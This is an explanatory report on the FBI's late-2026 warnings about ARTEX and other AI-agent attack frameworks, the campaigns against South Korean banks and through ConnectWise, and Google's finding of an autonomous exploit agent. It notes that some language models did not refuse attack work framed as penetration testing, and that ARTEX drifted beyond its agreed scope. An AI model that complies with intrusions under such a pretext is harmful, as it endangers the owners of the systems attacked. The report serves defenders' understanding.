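# The FBI's November 2026 warning on automated cyberattacks and Google's report on autonomous attacks

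## What the FBI and Google published in November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned organisations about ARTEX, a freely available tool that uses artificial intelligence to do most of the work of breaking into computer systems. Its developer had described it as a tool for authorised security testing, but attackers began using it within weeks. The notice, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), covers attacks in ten sectors, from banking to healthcare. Some intruders went from first targeting a system to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Three days after the notice, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). It describes exploit_agent, a different system that Google's researchers found on an attacker's server and that turned published security patches into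 attacks without human involvement. On 5 December, the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to AI-driven attacks in general in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026).

### The terms

Suppose a dental practice's online booking software mistakenly lets visitors open a staff page without logging in. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A customer notices it and tells the vendor. The vendor issues a corrected version, called a patch, and the flaw gets a number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, where each entry is called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures).

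Most practices install the patch that week, but one doesn't because nobody there maintains the machine that runs the page. Two months later, an attacker reads that practice's appointment book using an exploit, which is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. By then the vulnerability is an N-day, meaning it has been disclosed and patched but is still open on systems that haven't been updated. It would have been a zero-day if attackers had been using it before the vendor knew about it.

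A patch protects only the machines that have it installed. It can also help attackers break into the others, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw that was fixed. exploit_agent automated the process of turning a patch into an exploit.

Many break-ins don't depend on a missing patch. The weaknesses that the FBI lists for ARTEX include weak administrator passwords and web interfaces with no login check. These count as vulnerabilities when they result from how someone set up a system, but they often have no CVE number, and a fully updated machine can have them.

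The dental practice could also hire someone to look for such weaknesses by trying to break into its systems. An authorised attempt of this kind is called a penetration test, and ARTEX is an open-source framework for running them. An attacker can use the same software without the owner's permission. ARTEX works through AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that plans a series of steps towards a goal and carries them out with the tools it is connected to. Software that coordinates agents and tools through the stages of an intrusion is called an attack framework. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls such software "agentic offensive frameworks", a phrase used in both its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) and Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). CISA counts ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI among them.

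Both FBI notices include indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as IP addresses or file names, that suggest an intrusion.

### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | A developer using the name "Autumn-27" releases ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub |
| August | Earliest misuse of ARTEX that the FBI dates ("at least August") |
| 29 September | President Trump orders federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of AI |
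| 8 October | The developer withdraws the ARTEX repository after reports of abuse |
| 30 October | Google and its security-consulting business Mandiant publish guidance on ARTEX and similar frameworks |
| 6 November | Microsoft publishes an article on ARTEX attacks against the financial sector |
| 13 November | The FBI issues its FLASH on ARTEX |
| 16 November | Google publishes its report on autonomous attacks |
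| 17–19 November | Trade and local outlets reproduce the FLASH |
| 30 November | CISA dates its guidance on the whole class of frameworks, and emails it to subscribers the next morning |
| 5 December | The FBI issues its public service announcement |

The FBI says ARTEX was released in July, while Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, says August. The difference may be only days. The FBI estimates that ARTEX gathered 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub "stars" (users' bookmarks) within ten weeks. If those ten weeks ran up to the withdrawal on 8 October, they began on 30 July.

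The FBI issued its warning five weeks after the developer had taken the tool down. The withdrawal had little effect because other people had already copied and modified the code, and a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, was also in circulation. Greig reported that the developer denied any responsibility for crimes committed with the tool.

Unlike the FBI in November, CISA said in its guidance that it had itself responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The number of incidents is unknown, and a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. CISA said the frameworks let attackers work faster and against more targets, but that the techniques and vulnerabilities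 are the ones attackers used before.

On 1 December the FBI's director, Kash Patel, posted on X to promote Countershift, the bureau's six-step resilience programme. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, treated that post and CISA's alert as two advisories from the same week. However, Patel's post was not a further threat notice, so it doesn't belong in a count of official warnings.

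### A FLASH and a PSA

A FLASH is an FBI alert that gives technical details of a current threat to the people who run organisations' networks and monitor them for intruders. The ARTEX notice follows the usual layout, with a short summary and then a long table of what attackers did with the tool, phase by phase. The table matches each action to its code in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A security team can check whether its own monitoring would detect the behaviour in any given row. The FBI marked the document TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may share it.

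A PSA is a public service announcement from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public reports online crime. PSAs have a broader audience, and many warn individuals about scams. The December PSA, however, is aimed mainly at businesses and government agencies, as Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. It contains about a hundred IP addresses, notes on how attackers probe login systems, and advice on cloud administration that most householders would not understand.

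In this case, the FLASH and the PSA differ more in scope than in difficulty. The FLASH is about one tool. In the PSA, the FBI calls ARTEX "one example of a broader shift", names law enforcement among the targets, updates the indicators and explains how to tell ARTEX from other AI-driven activity. The bureau asks organisations to read the PSA together with the FLASH, which has a table of techniques that the PSA does not repeat. The FBI named no victims in the PSA and gave no count of incidents, as ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) pointed out.

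### Why the FBI writes "Super Intelligence"

The FBI is not reporting that attackers have a superintelligence, though the PSA's title could easily alarm a reader without background. The term usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

The PSA takes the term "SI" from the executive order of 29 September. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, and under it "SI" means whatever US law already defines as AI. "SI" in the PSA therefore means the same as "AI".

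The FLASH supports this reading. The FBI also refers to "super intelligence (SI) agents" there, but the models it identifies behind them are ordinary products, namely Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and several Chinese models. Attackers used models from the DeepSeek Flash family most, which the FBI attributed partly to their relatively low cost. CISA also uses the new term, but Giella found that some federal agencies still write "AI", so different wording in two government notices is not evidence that they describe different threats.

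### Whether the FBI and Google acted together

Google published its report at around the same time as the FBI's warning, but no public evidence has emerged that the two organizations coordinated.

The limited evidence suggests that the FBI and Google worked separately. The FBI issued the FLASH in its own name. Four Google employees signed the 16 November report, which links in its opening lines to Google's 30 October ARTEX article for background on attack frameworks. That article covered the FBI's subject two weeks before the FLASH came out. CISA later listed the FLASH and Google's October article as further reading, but not Google's November report. The only outside contributor CISA credited was Canada's cyber security centre.

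The FBI's FLASH and Google's report came out three days apart, which is not much of a coincidence given how many organisations were writing about these tools. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from the network company's threat researchers, appeared on 13 November, the same day as the FLASH. Greig reported that Amazon also published a study that day. The attacks themselves are a more likely cause of the timing than a shared plan. By then ARTEX had featured in breaches at South Korean and Japanese financial institutions that became national scandals. The FBI also drew on published research for the FLASH, including a count of exposed ARTEX consoles by the security firm Censys, so some overlap with what companies had written is to be expected.

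The most striking claims in the two publications concern different software. The figure of under three hours comes from intrusions with ARTEX, a tool used by many groups, with people still setting its objectives. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) centres on the finding that a system exploited patched flaws without human input. That finding concerns a single framework, which *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) identifies as exploit_agent, used by Russian-speaking hackers. Combining these claims would describe a freely available tool that picks its own victims and takes over their networks in three hours, which neither the FBI nor Google has reported.

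The publishers' interests differ too. Google sells security products, and *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), its short notice announcing the report, also promotes Google's AI defence service. This commercial interest is relevant to what Google chose to emphasise, but it is not a reason to reject the findings.

### Two warnings with two start dates

Some coverage confuses the FBI's November FLASH with its December PSA. Writing in Newsweek on the day of the PSA, Skinner correctly described it as building on the FLASH, but later in the article quoted the FLASH's sentence dating ARTEX misuse to August as part of "the FBI's announcement". The mistake is easy to make because the corresponding sentence in the PSA follows the same pattern.

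Two articles that repeat the FLASH add to the confusion, but neither is a new warning. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) repeated the FLASH's main points on 17 November. Two days later, *FBI warning* (JC Post, 2026), from a local news site in Kansas, reproduced much of the FLASH's text under a general headline about AI and hackers.

The JC Post version says attackers made "attempted sign-ins" to more than 2,250 customers' systems after a breach at the IT company ConnectWise. A copy of the PDF on the FBI's site says the breach gave them "access" to those systems, which is far more serious. The rest of the reprint follows the PDF almost word for word, so the FBI probably revised the sentence. Both versions belong to a notice dated 13 November, and it is not clear which wording came first. Anyone quoting the figure should check the current PDF.

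The FBI gives different start dates in the two documents. In the FLASH, it traces attacks with ARTEX, in any sector, to "at least August 2026". In the PSA, it dates AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, to "at least October 2026". The FBI has not explained the difference, though the two dates refer to different activity.

That does not fully resolve the problem, because attacks with ARTEX are themselves AI-enabled attacks. The FBI had already listed government, energy and healthcare among ARTEX's targets since August, so AI-enabled attacks on such organisations cannot have started in October. October most probably marks the start of the particular campaigns that the FBI had learned of through reports and investigations since the FLASH, and that supplied the new indicators. The words "at least" allow for this, since they make each date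 the latest possible start.

The earlier date is the better starting point for an organisation searching its records for signs of ARTEX. A search that begins in October would miss two months in which, according to the FBI, attackers were already using the tool.

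## How ARTEX, the tool named by the FBI, automates an intrusion

ARTEX runs on the attacker's server and attacks the target over the internet. The user, called the operator, gives it instructions through a web page called the console. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) explains that an organisation won't find a copy of ARTEX on its own computers. It may still find other things the attackers installed, such as remote-access programs.

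### From a goal to a series of steps

An ARTEX run starts with a goal in ordinary language. According to the FBI, the framework translates the goal into commands, and specialised agents carry them out. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that in frameworks of this kind, a planner splits the goal into steps, runs tools to complete them, then reads the results and picks the next move.

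The security company CrowdStrike observed much the same arrangement in an ARTEX campaign in October. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises CrowdStrike's findings: the agents worked in a hierarchy, shared information about the state of the attack, and switched to another path when blocked.

Suppose an operator wants administrator access at a freight company. The planner has one agent list everything the company has on the internet, which includes an old portal for hauliers. Another agent examines the portal and finds an administrator's password that a programmer left in the page's code. The planner receives this result, and the next step is to try the password. If it works, agents check what the account can reach and continue from there; otherwise, the model proposes something else. This example is invented, but the FBI has observed ARTEX attackers mapping a target's systems, using passwords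 left in web code and testing what stolen credentials allow.

Ordinary vulnerability scanners have long run thousands of checks without supervision, but they mostly work through a fixed list and produce a report, and a person decides what to do next. In ARTEX, a language model makes that decision and the run continues. Two of the signs of AI-driven attacks in the FBI's December PSA fit this design: the attacking system quickly modifies failed requests, and it uses credentials it has just discovered.

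### What the operator still does

The FBI says ARTEX needs "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting". Greig reported that Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, described frameworks like ARTEX in similar words. Joensen (2026), in *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, went further and described a tool with no human in the loop. Joensen works for the security firm Baldur and had tested ARTEX against the firm's internet domain.

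Reports on real attacks describe a larger role for people. According to The Hacker News, people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the campaigns documented by early December. Trent also describes a human operator directing the agents in the October campaign.

These accounts are compatible. Once set up, ARTEX can go from a domain name to an attack without further instructions, but the attackers in the documented campaigns chose to keep supervising it. They also did the work before a run, including hosting the console, connecting a language model, picking a target and stating the goal. "Autonomous" in the FLASH's title fairly describes the steps between the goal and the result, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the software decides whom to attack.

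An attack that needs a supervisor can still grow very large, because supervising takes much less time than doing the work by hand. According to Trent, the operator in the October campaign directed attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, or about 18 organisations a day. The Hacker News reported that the attackers planted malware at only nine of the organisations, so most of the attempts probably did not get far.

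### The models that ARTEX uses

ARTEX has no built-in language model, so it queries an outside model that the operator has connected and acts on the answers. Besides Claude and GPT, the FBI lists Grok, made by the American company xAI, and the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Joensen's test used GLM-5.3 through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models.

The same ARTEX code can do more when an operator connects a better model, so a judgement about what it could do in October may soon be out of date.

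The FBI attributes the popularity of DeepSeek Flash models among attackers to their low cost, their balance of capabilities and their lack of "observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. According to the FBI, the models did not visibly refuse when attackers presented the work as a security test. They might still refuse an openly criminal request.

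The finding about which models were most common is better supported than the explanation for it, because researchers can see which model an installation uses but have to infer why the operator chose it. The finding also covers only the installations that researchers were able to examine, and more careful attackers may prefer different models. The FBI gave no percentages. CrowdStrike's account of the October campaign is consistent with the finding, since Trent says the group behind it relied mainly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

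Cost is a plausible motive because the agents process enormous amounts of text. In one intrusion from that campaign, planning alone took about 1.4 billion input tokens, according to Trent. A token is a piece of text, typically a little shorter than an English word, so the model read the equivalent of roughly a billion words, not counting the other agents' work. Some attackers avoid paying for this themselves. Amazon found groups that used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services and then used those credentials to pay for more credential theft, Greig reported.

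Because ARTEX needs an outside model, a company that notices an attack running through its service can try to stop it by closing the account. The operator can then connect a different model or use a stolen account. Several of the listed developers also publish models that anyone can download and run, and no company can withdraw those.

### What automation changes for the attacker

The FBI says that agents take over the time-consuming work of listing a target's systems and exploiting their weaknesses during an intrusion. Small groups can therefore run several campaigns at once, on a scale they could not manage before. In one intrusion, attackers catalogued more than 110,000 entries in the directory that a Windows network keeps of its users and computers. CISA adds that the frameworks let attackers pursue a greater variety of attack paths.

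The extra capacity also changes which systems are worth attacking. A skilled intruder with a week to spend would usually start with a company's important systems and might never look at a supplier portal built ten years ago. An agent can check the portal with a few more requests. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly effective against such peripheral systems. Its examples include partner and supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, employee applications, sales-support systems, legacy services, connections to other companies' software, and applications that different parts of a business have built for themselves, which a central security team may not know about.

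A neglected portal can be valuable to an attacker because of the systems it connects to. In the PSA, the FBI says that AI-driven attacks "rapidly chain together multiple low-level misconfigurations" to gain administrative control. Each misconfiguration might be a low priority to fix, and a patient person could find the same chain. The FBI also warns that an attacker could use ARTEX to compromise a weakly protected supplier and then move into a larger customer's network.

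The FBI's claim about skill is less well supported. According to the FLASH, ARTEX lets people with "minimal expertise" carry out sophisticated campaigns. This is plausible given the tool's design, because the model supplies knowledge that the operator lacks, and Resecurity's *When AI Becomes the Attacker* argues that a range of AI testing agents lower the barrier to finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A beginner can start an ARTEX run, but the October campaign is poor evidence of how far a beginner would get, because the group behind it was experienced. CrowdStrike has traced the group's activity back to 2021.

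Attackers were using AI agents at least a month before ARTEX came out. A statement to a June 2026 hearing of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described a suspected Chinese state-linked attacker who had used them against Asian technology firms. One agent combined open-source tools with a memory system, and it could map the target and move between tools based on its own reasoning. The attacker also used a multi-agent framework for penetration testing. In its October article on ARTEX and similar frameworks, Google said that in September it had seen the more advanced attackers starting to move from simple prompting to agents.

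Google and CISA agree that intrusions have become faster. Google's article calls the result "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions", a phrase about pace that is consistent with CISA's view that the techniques and vulnerabilities are the same as before. The difference between faster attacks and new techniques matters most to someone deciding what to buy or fix. If CISA is right, organisations could already have found and closed the weaknesses that ARTEX finds, and they now have less time to do it.

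### The cost of speed

ARTEX works quickly, but the FBI says it also produces large volumes of traffic that may set off alerts. Its agents learn by trial and error, so they make many failed attempts, which leave records. In one case the FBI describes, the attackers sent more than 500 requests to a website to guess the names of its folders. A careful human intruder might spread such a search over weeks or skip it. Google's researchers came to a similar view of the automated tools in their November report. Otto summarised their view as trading stealth for speed.

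Noise helps the defender only if something reacts to it in time. An alert that an analyst reads the next morning is of little use when the attackers needed three hours. The FBI likewise warns that defenders get "limited time" for a coordinated response.

The early stages of an intrusion are noisy, but defenders can't rely on the later ones being noisy too. Trent reported that the agents in the October campaign deliberately avoided computers with endpoint detection software, which watches a machine for signs of intrusion. The FBI describes similar behaviour in the FLASH, where attackers listed the Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike's product. An organisation that has such software on most of its computers should therefore expect attackers to target the others.

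### The same tool for testers and attackers

Security teams use software like ARTEX to probe their own defences before attackers do, as TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) noted. The FBI recommends automated testing in its PSA, reasoning that occasional tests by people show only how well a network withstands attacks at human speed. But the software cannot reliably check whether a system's owner has given permission. The language model cannot either, which helps explain why attackers can get its help by presenting an attack as a penetration test.

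According to the FBI, the developer said that ARTEX was for authorised testing "within defined scopes". A scope is the list of systems that the owner has agreed to have attacked. ARTEX does not seem to keep to its scope very well. In Joensen's test, it soon began to consider unrelated companies that resembled the target. Joensen also warns that a web address that once belonged to a client may now lead to another company's server, so a tool that attacks everything under the client's name would attack that company too.

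This was one firm's experience with one model, in an article written to show how fragile ARTEX is. But the same problem could lead even an honest tester with a signed contract to attack a business that never agreed to be tested, and that business could not easily tell the test from a real intrusion.

### Copies, variants and a paid version

The Wall Street Journal, cited by Greig, identified the developer, known on GitHub as Autumn-27, as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer named Li Puhua. The Hacker News reported that the developer withdrew the code on 8 October and announced that ARTEX would become closed source. This suggests that the developer intends to continue the project without publishing the code.

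An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November it had nearly 18,500 stars, around ten times as many as the FBI estimated for the original. Users had also made more than 6,900 forks, or copies in their own accounts that they can modify. On 20 November a new fork appeared about every two minutes. Making a fork takes a click, so these numbers are better evidence of curiosity than of use. But with so many copies, removing one repository can no longer take the code out of circulation.

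Some variants have new names, such as ScopeWeaver. The FBI describes ARTEX PRO as a commercial version, while The Hacker News counts it among the renamed forks. It could be both, if someone is charging for a modified copy. These versions can also put their users at risk. At least one copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to get in, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

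### How many installations there are

The FBI said in the FLASH that researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles open to the internet as of early November. A later count reached 8,427, but the two counts measure different things, so they don't show that ARTEX grew fivefold in a few weeks.

The first figure comes from Censys, which scans the internet. The company's own article, *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026), gives a slightly lower number, 1,465 hosts. The FBI may have used a later scan or counted consoles, while Censys counted the machines running them.

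The 8,427 figure reached most readers through The Hacker News, which credits "researchers tracking the framework" and links to an article by the security company Intezer. The researchers searched records that another company, Validin, had collected between 1 June and 24 November, looking for the small icon that a browser shows for the ARTEX console. Every known build has this icon, including the translation and the renamed forks.

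| Source | Period | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | Early November | Machines with an exposed console | 1,465 |
| FBI | Early November | Exposed consoles | Over 1,600 |
| The Hacker News | Week to 24 November | Consoles online during the week | About 4,200 |
| The Hacker News | 1 June to 24 November | All consoles seen, by IP address | 8,427 |

The largest number is a running total of every console that appeared in the records over almost six months, even if it disappeared the next day. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for no more than about eight days, so at any time most of those counted so far had already gone. The total also counts a console twice if its operator moves it to a new IP address. The final week's figure of about 4,200 is the closest match to the FBI's, although it covers a whole week and comes from a different company's data.

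ARTEX was still growing in November, but that explains only part of the gap. The researchers found 831 consoles up to the withdrawal and between 900 and 1,300 new ones each week after it. At that rate, their running total would already have been between 4,400 and 6,000 on 5 November, the day Censys published its article. Most of the difference from 1,465 therefore comes from how each group counted.

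The developer's withdrawal of the code on 8 October clearly failed to stop the spread of ARTEX. In the later count, 7,596 of the 8,427 consoles, about 90%, first appeared after that date. The count doesn't establish that the withdrawal caused this growth, because ARTEX was already spreading quickly. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, so most of the 831 that predate the withdrawal must date from September and early October, when the average was well over 100 a week. News coverage of the attacks and the English translation could account for much of the later growth.

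Many consoles belong to researchers and to security teams that carry out authorised tests rather than to attackers, as The Hacker News acknowledges, and some of the November growth may come from defenders who installed ARTEX to study it after reading the warnings. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported that at least a tenth of the exposed installations found by early November were in use alongside other malicious tools. That is a reason for suspicion, though testers also run offensive tools. The headline's claim that copies "leaked" is misleading, because the researchers found servers on which people had installed ARTEX, and the code had been public since July.

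Of the consoles with a readable title, 80% were in Chinese and 19% in English. The language reflects the version installed, and an operator may speak another language, so it does not establish who runs the consoles either.

The counts can also be too low, because they leave out consoles behind a firewall or on a private network. For this reason, the FBI thinks the true number of installations is "likely significantly higher". Competent attackers have good reason to hide their consoles, so testers, hobbyists and careless criminals may be overrepresented among the exposed ones. A single operator can also use one console to direct attacks on hundreds of organisations. The number of consoles is useful evidence of how easily people can get ARTEX, but it can't be used to estimate how many attacks are under way.

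## The attacks behind the FBI warning

In the FLASH, the FBI singles out two ARTEX campaigns, one that hit South Korean financial institutions and one that went through a backup service run by ConnectWise, an American company that makes software for IT providers. News outlets had already covered both for weeks, and their reports give far more detail than the FBI does. On some points, those reports support a weaker claim than the FBI's.

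### The South Korean financial institutions

Smalley (2026) reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the South Korean breaches came to light on 30 September. Park (2026) reported in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* that by 5 October attackers had hit seven financial firms and exposed information on more than 67,000 people. A day later, Smalley gave a figure of at least 68,000.

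The number of customers affected varied widely between firms. Shinhan Bank said the attack affected about 25,000 of its customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). The three banks' figures total about 25,200, so more than 60% of the people affected must have been customers of other firms.

The data exposed at Shinhan included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. Criminals can't empty an account with that information alone, but they can use it to pose convincingly as the bank when they call customers. In *South Korea Probes Suspected AI Role in Bank Breaches*, Abdullahi (2026) therefore warned of phishing and fraud.

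South Korean officials were cautious about the role of AI. On 6 October, President Lee Jae Myung said "signs have emerged" that attackers had used AI agents in at least some of the attacks, Smalley reported. By then, investigators had found traces of ARTEX, and the authorities had identified 33 IP addresses. The next day, CrowdStrike published findings that attributed the breaches to an unidentified attacker, believed to speak Chinese, who used ARTEX and large language models, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Coker (2026) reported in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that one of the models was Claude.

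Researchers probably established this by examining an ARTEX installation that the attacker was using. In the FLASH, one of the three notes that the FBI gives for the South Korean case also supports its remarks on "attacker-controlled ARTEX instances". Examining the installation would provide much better evidence than fast traffic alone, though that evidence might not cover all seven firms.

The FBI's summary is firmer than the Korean reports in two ways. It attributes the whole total of about 67,000 people to campaigns that used ARTEX, whereas the president said that some of the attacks used it. It also says the attackers exfiltrated (copied out) the data, whereas the early reports mostly describe the data as exposed. The FBI may have known more by November, but its total closely matches the figure in the press on 5 October, so that total may be an early count.

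The attacker's identity is not publicly known. The FBI calls the attacks financially motivated, and a Chinese-speaking attacker does not necessarily work for the Chinese state. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson denied any knowledge of the incidents.

### How one supplier opens a path to its customers

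ConnectWise Cloud Backup, formerly called SkyKick, protects the data that companies keep in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. To copy a customer's email and files, it needs permission to access the customer's account. In Microsoft's cloud, each customer organisation has a separate area, called a tenant. An administrator approves the application once, and after that the application signs in with its own credential, so no employee has to type a password or confirm the sign-in on a phone.

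Suppose a dental practice uses such a service. Even if its staff have strong passwords and its computers are fully patched, someone who steals the backup application's credential can enter the practice's Microsoft tenant, because the practice has authorized that application. The thief can then try the credential on every other customer of the service.

Customers may not remember granting the permission. Robert Cioffi, whose company in Yonkers, New York, manages IT for other businesses, learned of the compromise on 16 October. He recalled only that the company had "touched SkyKick on a couple of projects", according to *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026). His team needed several hours to establish that neither the company nor its customers were affected.

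Attackers were exploiting suppliers this way long before ARTEX. In 2021, the REvil ransomware gang compromised 60 direct customers of the software company Kaseya and, through them, around 1,500 other businesses, according to The Record.

### What the attackers achieved through ConnectWise

Microsoft published its account of the case on 21 October in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). It blamed Storm-0940, its name for a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state.

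The group first tried guessing passwords, making more than 151,000 failed attempts on 327 accounts at eight organisations over four days ending on 14 October, according to Kapko (2026) in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*. Greig adds that nearly 98% of the activity produced lockout responses, so most of the guesses went to accounts that were no longer accepting any. The campaign failed despite its speed, and on 15 October the group turned to ConnectWise.

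Microsoft said that Storm-0940 used ARTEX to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) says more clearly that the group attempted sign-ins at that many tenants. Microsoft's ambiguous wording may explain why one version of the FLASH says the attackers gained access to them. Kapko reports much less from Microsoft on how many attempts succeeded.

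| Stage of the attack | What Microsoft disclosed |
|---|---|
| Attempted sign-ins | More than 2,250 tenants |
| Successful sign-ins | No number |
| Further activity after signing in | "Multiple customer environments", no number |
| Theft of data | No number; a successful sign-in does not prove it |

The attackers got further in some tenants. According to Kapko, the agents explored the customer's directory, changed application credentials so they could return, and made changes involving privileged roles.

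Microsoft said the group tried to sign in to the tenants 2,900 times per minute, but Kapko gives 2,900 per minute as the peak rate of failed sign-ins in the earlier password-guessing campaign. This could be a coincidence, but Microsoft's summary probably combined the speed of one campaign with the tenant count of the other. At 2,900 attempts per minute, trying each of 2,250 tenants once would take about 47 seconds.

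ConnectWise detected the breach on 16 October (McCallion, 2026, *ConnectWise breach*). The next day, it reported in a security advisory that it had found unauthorised application identities associated with Cloud Backup (Kovar, 2026, *ConnectWise CTO*). It took three cloud services offline while it investigated whether attackers had full access to clients' systems through stolen tokens, digital passes that can stand in for a password (Palmer, 2026, *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*). ConnectWise had fully restored Cloud Backup on 28 October.

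ConnectWise also said it had observed "no successful threat activity" on its own environments, McCallion reported. This is compatible with Microsoft's account, because someone with the application's credential can sign in to Microsoft's cloud without accessing ConnectWise's servers. But it doesn't show how the attackers got the credential, and neither Kapko nor Greig explains this.

ConnectWise's technology chief, David Raissipour, spoke of helping the thousands of partners affected, according to *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack* (Haranas, 2026). The shutdown also affected partners whose customers' systems the attackers never entered, so this figure is not a count of break-ins.

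Greig reported that Microsoft linked the attack to Storm-0940 by matching IP addresses that ConnectWise had published with addresses from Microsoft's own investigations. The match is useful evidence, although different attackers sometimes use the same servers. The press accounts contain less detail about how Microsoft recognised ARTEX inside customers' tenants. An ordinary script could have tried a stolen credential on thousands of tenants. Agents would have been more useful after a successful sign-in, because each customer's directory is set up differently.

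The October attacks CrowdStrike described, on more than 200 organisations, may overlap with Storm-0940's attacks. ThreatRoundup reports that CrowdStrike attributes the October attacks to a group it calls Vapor Panda, and Storm-0940 was using the same tool against hundreds of organisations around that time. But Microsoft lists no other known names for Storm-0940, according to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026). Until someone establishes whether the groups are the same, adding the two sets of victims could count some of them twice.

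### The three-hour figure

The claim that some intrusions took less than three hours also comes from Microsoft. The FBI cites the same note for it as for the ConnectWise case, and both Greig and IntelFusions attribute it to Microsoft's report. According to IntelFusions, the time is measured from when the attackers first targeted an organisation to when they had privileged access to its cloud infrastructure. The FBI leaves out the word "cloud", so a reader of the FLASH might wrongly think the attackers took over an entire office network.

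Greig reported that Microsoft observed this in "multiple instances", but gave neither an exact number nor an average. All of the instances involved one group. Microsoft also said that "the majority of the targeting wasn't successful", so the figure describes only the faster of the successful attacks. An organisation can't use it to estimate how long a typical ARTEX attack takes or how likely one is to succeed.

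It is also unclear whether any of these intrusions began with the ConnectWise credential. If some did, those attackers started with an application that already had extensive permissions, which would make the three hours less remarkable.

According to Greig, Canadian officials said they had dealt with attacks that went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. If the officials timed these attacks themselves, their figure is a second measurement. But they may have borrowed Microsoft's description, which also gives a limit of three hours and ends at privileged cloud access.

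Microsoft's figure is hard to compare with times for intrusions run by people, because published times often measure something else. Security companies commonly report "breakout time", which starts when an intruder is already inside a network and ends when they move to another machine. Microsoft's measurement starts earlier and ends at a different event. Reinfeld (2026), in *What happens when security tools go dark before the ransomware*, describes a ransomware crew that disabled security tools on 40 computers in two hours. That is also a poor baseline, because it is a single case from an opinion article and covers a different stage of an attack.

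The fairest way to judge how much time ARTEX saved would be to compare this intrusion with Storm-0940's own intrusions before it adopted the tool, timed in the same way. Neither Greig nor IntelFusions reports that comparison, so the time saved can't be determined from the three-hour figure. Still, the figure shows that a defender may have only an afternoon to respond, which is reason enough to plan for such fast attacks.

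Microsoft also argued that AI matters because agents can work through nights, weekends and holidays and try several ways in at once. A group that needed three hours per victim before ARTEX could still attack many more victims with it.

### CISA's "numerous" incidents

CISA's statement about the incidents it had responded to provides evidence that attackers used these tools against American public bodies. Neither of the two campaigns the FBI named establishes this.

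The "numerous" incidents in the statement could be twenty or several hundred, and CISA did not say how many led to data theft. ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) noted that the agency published no incident details or indicators. CISA also did not break the incidents down by framework, so ARTEX may account for most of them or only a few.

Greig reported CISA's statement alongside a long list of recent breaches, including ones at the departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, the CIA and the FBI. CISA linked none of those breaches to AI frameworks, so the agencies on the list can't be assumed to be the victims it left unnamed. The technology outages of November are no better evidence of such attacks, because officials attributed most of them to technical problems, Skinner reported, although the Department of Agriculture did report a security incident.

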